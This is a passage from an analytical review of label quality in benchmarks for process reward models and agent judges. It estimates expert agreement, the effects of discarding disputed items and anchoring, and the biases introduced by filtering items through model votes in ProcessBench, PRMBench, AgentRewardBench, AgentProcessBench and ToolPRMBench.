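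Two annotators can make the same mistake, so neither measure shows that the labels are correct. Agreement also depends heavily on the task. People without special training agreed almost perfectly about the puzzles in BIG-Bench Mistake, while annotators with doctoral-level training often disagreed about solutions to Olympiad problems.

### ProcessBench: three matching answers

Zheng and colleagues had three experts identify the first error in each ProcessBench solution, or say that there was none. If the three disagreed, a fourth expert labelled the solution, and then a fifth if necessary, until three labels matched. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of the five labels matched.

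The table shows how often the first three experts agreed on the remaining solutions. The last two columns give an estimated score for a single expert and the score of o1-mini, the best judge in the original study.

| Set | First three agreed, flawed solutions | First three agreed, sound solutions | One expert's F1 (estimate) | o1-mini's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% | 92 | 93.2 |
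| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% | 90 | 88.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 87 | 87.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% | 85 | 82.4 |

The estimate follows from the number of experts that each solution needed. For flawed Omni-MATH solutions:

- In 47.8% of cases, all of the first three experts matched the final label.
- In 25.6%, the solution needed a fourth expert, so two of the first three matched it.
- In 26.6%, it needed a fifth, so two of the first four matched it.

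The chance that the first expert matched the final label is therefore 0.478 + 0.256 × 2/3 + 0.266 × 1/2, or 78%. The same calculation gives 92% for sound solutions, and the harmonic mean of the two is 85.

This estimate favors the expert, whose own answer helped determine the label and who could see a reference solution. It also leaves out the discarded solutions. Even so, o1-mini's average of 87.9 is nearly the same as the single expert's 88. A judge could still score higher, because a label based on three matching answers is more reliable than one expert's answer. But when two judges both score in the 80s, a gap of a few points may partly reflect which experts labeled the solutions.

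Three experts can also agree on a wrong label. In fewer than 1% of cases, mostly Olympiad-level problems, the annotators found no error in a solution whose final answer did not match the reference. Either they had missed an error or the reference answer was wrong, and Zheng and colleagues removed these solutions. When the final answer is right, there is no mismatch to reveal a missed error, so a solution whose faulty step the annotators missed would still be in the benchmark with the label "no error".

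### How discarding makes a benchmark cleaner but easier

Across the four sets, the first three experts agreed on about 66% of the solutions that stayed in ProcessBench, but on only about 46% of all the solutions they labelled, including the discarded ones. The published benchmark therefore doesn't fully show how hard the task is, even for experts.

Discarding disputed solutions can hide a difference between judges. Suppose annotators settle on a label for 70 of 100 solutions and the researchers discard the other 30. Two judges each judge 63 of the 70 correctly, so both score 90%. On the 30 disputed solutions, one would have judged 18 correctly and the other 9, so their scores over all 100 would have been 81% and 72%.

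This assumes that the disputed solutions each have a correct label, but some may not. A mistake can begin as a vague statement in one step and become a false equation in the next, and experts can reasonably disagree about which step is the first error. Discarding such cases removes noise. In other cases, the error is definite but subtle, and some experts overlook it. Discarding those cases removes the errors that would best distinguish a strong judge from a merely good one.

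The solutions discarded from ProcessBench probably include many subtle errors, since experts disagreed far more about flawed solutions than sound ones, and more about hard problems than easy ones. Users of a judge cannot discard difficult cases, so the judge may do worse in practice than on ProcessBench.

Researchers can keep disputed items by having the annotators discuss them, as AgentProcessBench did. This preserves the hard cases, but the label may depend on which annotator argued more persuasively. Researchers could also accept either of two neighbouring steps as the first error when the experts are split between them.

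### PRMBench: checking the planted errors

GPT-4o planted the errors in PRMBench, so the five volunteer annotators did not have to find them. They checked 10% of the items, or about 620, to see whether each change was correct and reasonable and whether the new version really differed from the original. Song and colleagues report that over 92% of these items passed the first check and over 98% passed the second.

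If the sample was representative, up to 8% of the benchmark's 6,216 items, or about 500, may contain a change that did not work as intended. The share of wrong step labels may differ from 8%, because an item has 13.4 steps on average and a faulty change might make one or several of their labels wrong.

The check could also miss some wrong labels. A volunteer might approve the inserted error without noticing that GPT-4o had also listed a correct step as wrong, as it did in the problem about the product of cosine terms. The steps that GPT-4o left alone count as correct because PRM800K's labellers approved them, so any mistake they missed is also in PRMBench.

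The human scores on the benchmark are more direct evidence about the labels. Three volunteers who judged the steps themselves scored 83.8 overall. Their scores by category were:

| Category | Human score | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | 80.2 | 50.4 |
| Non-circular logic | 81.7 | 58.8 |
| Empirical soundness | 84.8 | 73.7 |
| Step consistency | 85.0 | 71.1 |
| Domain consistency | 81.3 | 72.2 |
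| Confidence invariance | 86.1 | 78.6 |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | 81.6 | 60.3 |
| Deception resistance | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Multi-solution consistency | 96.2 | 99.4 |

People reproduced the redundancy labels nearly as well as the labels for factual errors, even though the redundancy labels look the most open to dispute because a redundant step can be true. The redundancy labels are therefore not arbitrary, and faulty labels cannot be the main reason for the PRM's low score on redundancy.

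The human scores also suggest that we should not expect a judge to reach 100. The volunteers fell 16 points short, which must be due partly to their own mistakes and partly to faulty labels, but we cannot tell from the scores alone how much each contributed.

### VersaPRM's training labels

MMLU-Pro-CoT's evaluation set has no step labels, so only the training set's labels, which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct produced, can be assessed for reliability. Zeng and colleagues checked 90 of the training set's 84,098 solutions by hand. They drew 30 questions and took three solutions to each, one that the model had passed and two that it had flagged. They agreed with the model on 83% of the passed solutions (25 of 30) and 70% of the flagged ones (42 of 60).

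Flagged solutions make up 56% of the dataset, so the weighted average is about 76%, which the researchers report as roughly 75%. The sample is small, so the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way.

This figure counts whole solutions, and a solution is counted if even one of its steps is mislabelled. If 24% of the solutions contain a mislabelled step, at least 20,000 (about 4%) of the dataset's 487,380 step labels are wrong. The negative labels are much less reliable than this suggests, because each flagged solution has only one, and the researchers estimate that about 30% of flagged solutions have an incorrect label.

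The researchers also tested how much the labelling model depended on its instructions. They had it relabel the same solutions without the definitions of good and bad steps or the correct answer to the question. Its agreement with the researchers fell only from 70% to 62% on the solutions it had originally flagged, but from 83% to 7% (2 of 30) on those it had originally passed. The model must have rejected at least 23 of the 25 solutions that the researchers considered sound.

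The experiment removed both aids at once, so it does not show which one mattered more. If the correct answer mattered more, the method would not work for open-ended legal arguments or other tasks without an answer key. According to the published instructions, the model receives a reference explanation of the answer, but the input template has no place for one. Adding explanations might be an easy way to improve the labels.

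Better labels can make a large difference in training. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* reports that a method designed for noisy labels raised average step-level F1 in mathematics by up to 27 percentage points.

### Where the 80% figure for PRM800K comes from

Zeng and colleagues describe their labels as comparable in accuracy to human ones, citing an estimate that PRM800K's human labels are around 80% accurate. If that estimate is right, it would matter beyond VersaPRM, because many math-trained PRMs learned from PRM800K and PRMBench took its original solutions from it.

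The only support for the figure is a footnote citing a discussion on PRM800K's GitHub page. Ecosyste.ms' *openai/prm800k issues and pull requests* lists two discussions there that question the labels, "Incorrect trainning data?" and "Question about the correctness of step-level rating", with three comments each. Zeng's team gives no sample size or method for the estimate, so it is closer to hearsay than to a measurement and cannot show that the model's labels are nearly as good as human ones.

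Lightman and colleagues monitored their labellers by screening them on 30 shared questions and later mixing in solutions with known labels. Publishing how often the labellers agreed with those known labels would give a much better estimate of label reliability.

### AgentRewardBench: how well a second expert would do

The best judge on AgentRewardBench had a precision of 69.8%. Experts agreed with each other 89.3% of the time, which helps in estimating how much of the judge's shortfall could come from the labels.

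For every 100 GPT-4o runs on WebArena, the first expert would accept 42.3, and the two experts would disagree about 10.7. If the disagreements split evenly, each expert would accept 5.35 runs that the other rejects, and both would accept 36.95. The second expert would then also accept 42.3 runs in total, for a precision of 36.95/42.3, or 87%, against the first expert's labels. The best judge reached 70.2% on WebArena.

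The even split is an assumption. If the second expert had been more lenient in every disagreement, that expert would have accepted 53 runs and had a precision of 80%. The last column of the table shows both calculations for the whole test set, assuming the experts would disagree just as often there.

| Precision | WebArena | All five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Second expert, disagreements split evenly | 87% | 80% |
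| Second expert, always the more lenient | 80% | 72% |
| Best judge | 70.2% | 69.8% |

Across all five benchmarks, the second expert's lead shrinks to ten points or less. Only 27% of these runs succeeded, so the same number of disagreements makes up a larger share of the accepted runs. Label noise might then seem to explain most of the judge's shortfall after all.

However, the second expert's precision reflects both that expert's mistakes and mistakes in the labels. If both experts err equally often and independently, each is wrong about 5.7% of the runs. If errors are also equally common in both directions, about 31 of the 1,106 test runs would be successes labelled as failures. The best judge accepted about 106 runs labelled as failures. Even if those included all 31 mislabelled runs, the other 75 would be the judge's own mistakes.

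The GPT-4o judge looks better on F1 because it misses few successes. Under the even split, the second expert's F1 equals the precision, 87 on WebArena and 80 overall, compared with 78.5 and 75.9 for the judge. The judge is therefore not far behind a human expert in overall accuracy, but it is too lenient for a user who wants only successful runs.

A strict evaluator can also exceed the second expert's estimated precision. Lù and colleagues found that the rule-based checkers reached 83.8% precision over all five benchmarks but rejected 44% of the successful runs.

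All these estimates are based on one agent and one set of tasks. Experts may agree more often on WorkArena++, where most runs fail, and less often on AssistantBench, where the answers come from the live web. Lù and colleagues could reduce this uncertainty by having a second expert label even 50 runs from each of the other four benchmarks.

### AgentProcessBench: labels made with suggestions from models

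The two annotators of each run in AgentProcessBench agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.767. Fan and colleagues had given them the official solutions and suggested labels from each of DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and told them to verify each step for themselves. The researchers added these aids because annotators in a pilot study found the steps on GAIA and tau2-Bench ambiguous and often disagreed.

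Suggestions like these can cause anchoring, a tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. If both annotators follow a wrong suggestion, they agree and the error goes into the benchmark unnoticed. To test for this, the researchers had a separate group label 100 randomly chosen runs without the models' suggestions. The new labels matched the original ones on 84.06% of the steps.

They conclude that the suggestions mainly made the work easier and probably did not introduce a substantial bias. Two facts support this conclusion. The final labels match each model's suggestions on only 66.9% to 72.1% of the steps, so the annotators often overruled the models. The suggestions also don't seem to have given those models much of an advantage as judges, since Gemini 3 Flash, which supplied none, scored higher than DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2.

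The drop in agreement from 89.1% to 84.06% means that the share of steps on which people disagreed rose by almost half, from 10.9% to 15.9%. If chance agreement was the same in both comparisons, kappa fell from 0.77 to about 0.66.

This drop may have occurred because the suggestions helped people notice real errors, some of which the new group missed. It may also have occurred through anchoring, with the suggestions pulling the original annotators towards the same mistakes. The two explanations predict different results on the disputed steps. If anchoring was the cause, the original labels there should match the models' suggestions much more often than the new labels do, and a third group working without suggestions should tend to side with the new labels. If the suggestions simply helped, careful re-examination should favour the original labels.

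The carry-forward rule makes both agreement figures less certain. If two annotators disagree about whether an early step is wrong, they may also disagree about every later step that depends on it. Annotators disagreed about roughly 135 of the about 850 steps in the 100 relabelled runs, but these disagreements could come from a much smaller number of separate disputes.

The rule of carrying errors forward also affects how useful the labels are. Fan and colleagues had judges label each step on its own merits instead, then used the labels to choose among eight attempts at each GAIA task. The share of tasks solved fell from 64.2% to 50.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking as the judge and from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini 3 Flash, but rose from 49.1% to 52.8% with DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking. There were only 53 tasks, so these changes amount to seven, three and two tasks. The rule seems to help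 good judges, so it may do more than make annotators agree.

Another experiment shows that the labels are at least fairly consistent. The researchers trained a model on 800 of the runs, rewarding it for matching the human labels, and its accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. Approving every step would score about 63%, so the model had learned something about the labels that carried over to other runs. But it could have learned the annotators' shared biases along with their sound judgments. If the researchers split the data by run and not by task, the training data also included other attempts at some of the test tasks.

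The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking, matched the labels on 81.6% of all steps, only about 2.5 points below people working without suggestions, although the two figures come from different sets of runs. A future judge that scores 90% might have better judgment than the people who worked without suggestions, or it might just share the biases of the models whose suggestions the original annotators saw.

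### ToolPRMBench: filtering by vote

To remove faulty items from ToolPRMBench, Li and colleagues used GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether the action marked as correct was strictly better than the other. They kept items with three yes votes, dropped items with three no votes, and had people check some of the items with mixed votes. They then compared 100 random items from the verified set with human judgments and found 96% agreement. With a sample of that size, the true figure could be from about 90% to 98%.

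A filter like this tends to favour the models that vote. It removes items on which all three prefer the "wrong" action and keeps those on which they all prefer the "correct" one. Some of the removed items are mislabelled, but others may be hard cases that all three models got wrong. This could be one reason why GPT-5 and Haiku scored so high on GTA and ToolTalk, between 82.5 and 93.0.

BFCL shows the opposite pattern. GPT-5 scored 44.1 there and Haiku 45.9, although both had voted on the items. GPT-5 would have scored 100 if it had approved every BFCL item and then judged each one the same way in the test. ToolPRM-GRPO, the small judge trained partly on BFCL items, scored 86.4.

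Random labelling errors cannot explain these results. They would pull every judge's score towards 50, but the ten general models in the study all scored below 50, averaging about 40. Also, if a random 30% of the labels were reversed, even a perfect judge would be expected to score only 70, far below ToolPRM-GRPO's 86.4. The labels on BFCL must follow some regular pattern that the trained judge learned and that conflicts with the general models' judgements.

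There are several possible reasons for this:

| Possible cause | How it could produce the scores | Evidence for or against |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed votes | Many BFCL items stayed in the set although GPT-5 had voted against them | People checked only some of the items with mixed votes |
| Different questions | GPT-5 tended to say yes when asked whether the marked action was better, but chose differently when it had to pick one | GPT-5 scored above 80 on the other three sets, which went through the same filter |
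| Systematic labelling errors | The model that wrote the corrections often preferred a needless or wrong action, and ToolPRM-GRPO learned to prefer it too | People agreed with 96 of the 100 sampled labels |
| Unusual tool rules | The right action depends on a rule that general models overlook, such as the one requiring "cd" before "cp" | This fits the published example but does not explain why GPT-5 would approve the items |
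| A fault in the test | The BFCL prompts cut off part of the history or mixed up the order of the actions | ToolPRM-GRPO would have to have learned from data with the same fault |

More than one of these could be true. The human check is some evidence against widespread labelling errors. BFCL probably supplied about a third of all the items, so a random sample of 100 should contain around 35 from it. The checkers disagreed with only four labels in the whole sample. But if they knew which action the benchmark marked as correct, they may have been too ready to accept it.

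Li's team could test most of these explanations with data it should already have. If GPT-5 scores close to 100 on the BFCL items it voted for and close to 0 on the rest, mixed votes are the cause. If it scores below 50 even on the items it voted for, the difference must come from how the filter and the test presented the two actions. People who don't know the labels could then judge the 111 BFCL test items to show whether GPT-5's choices or the benchmark's labels are correct.
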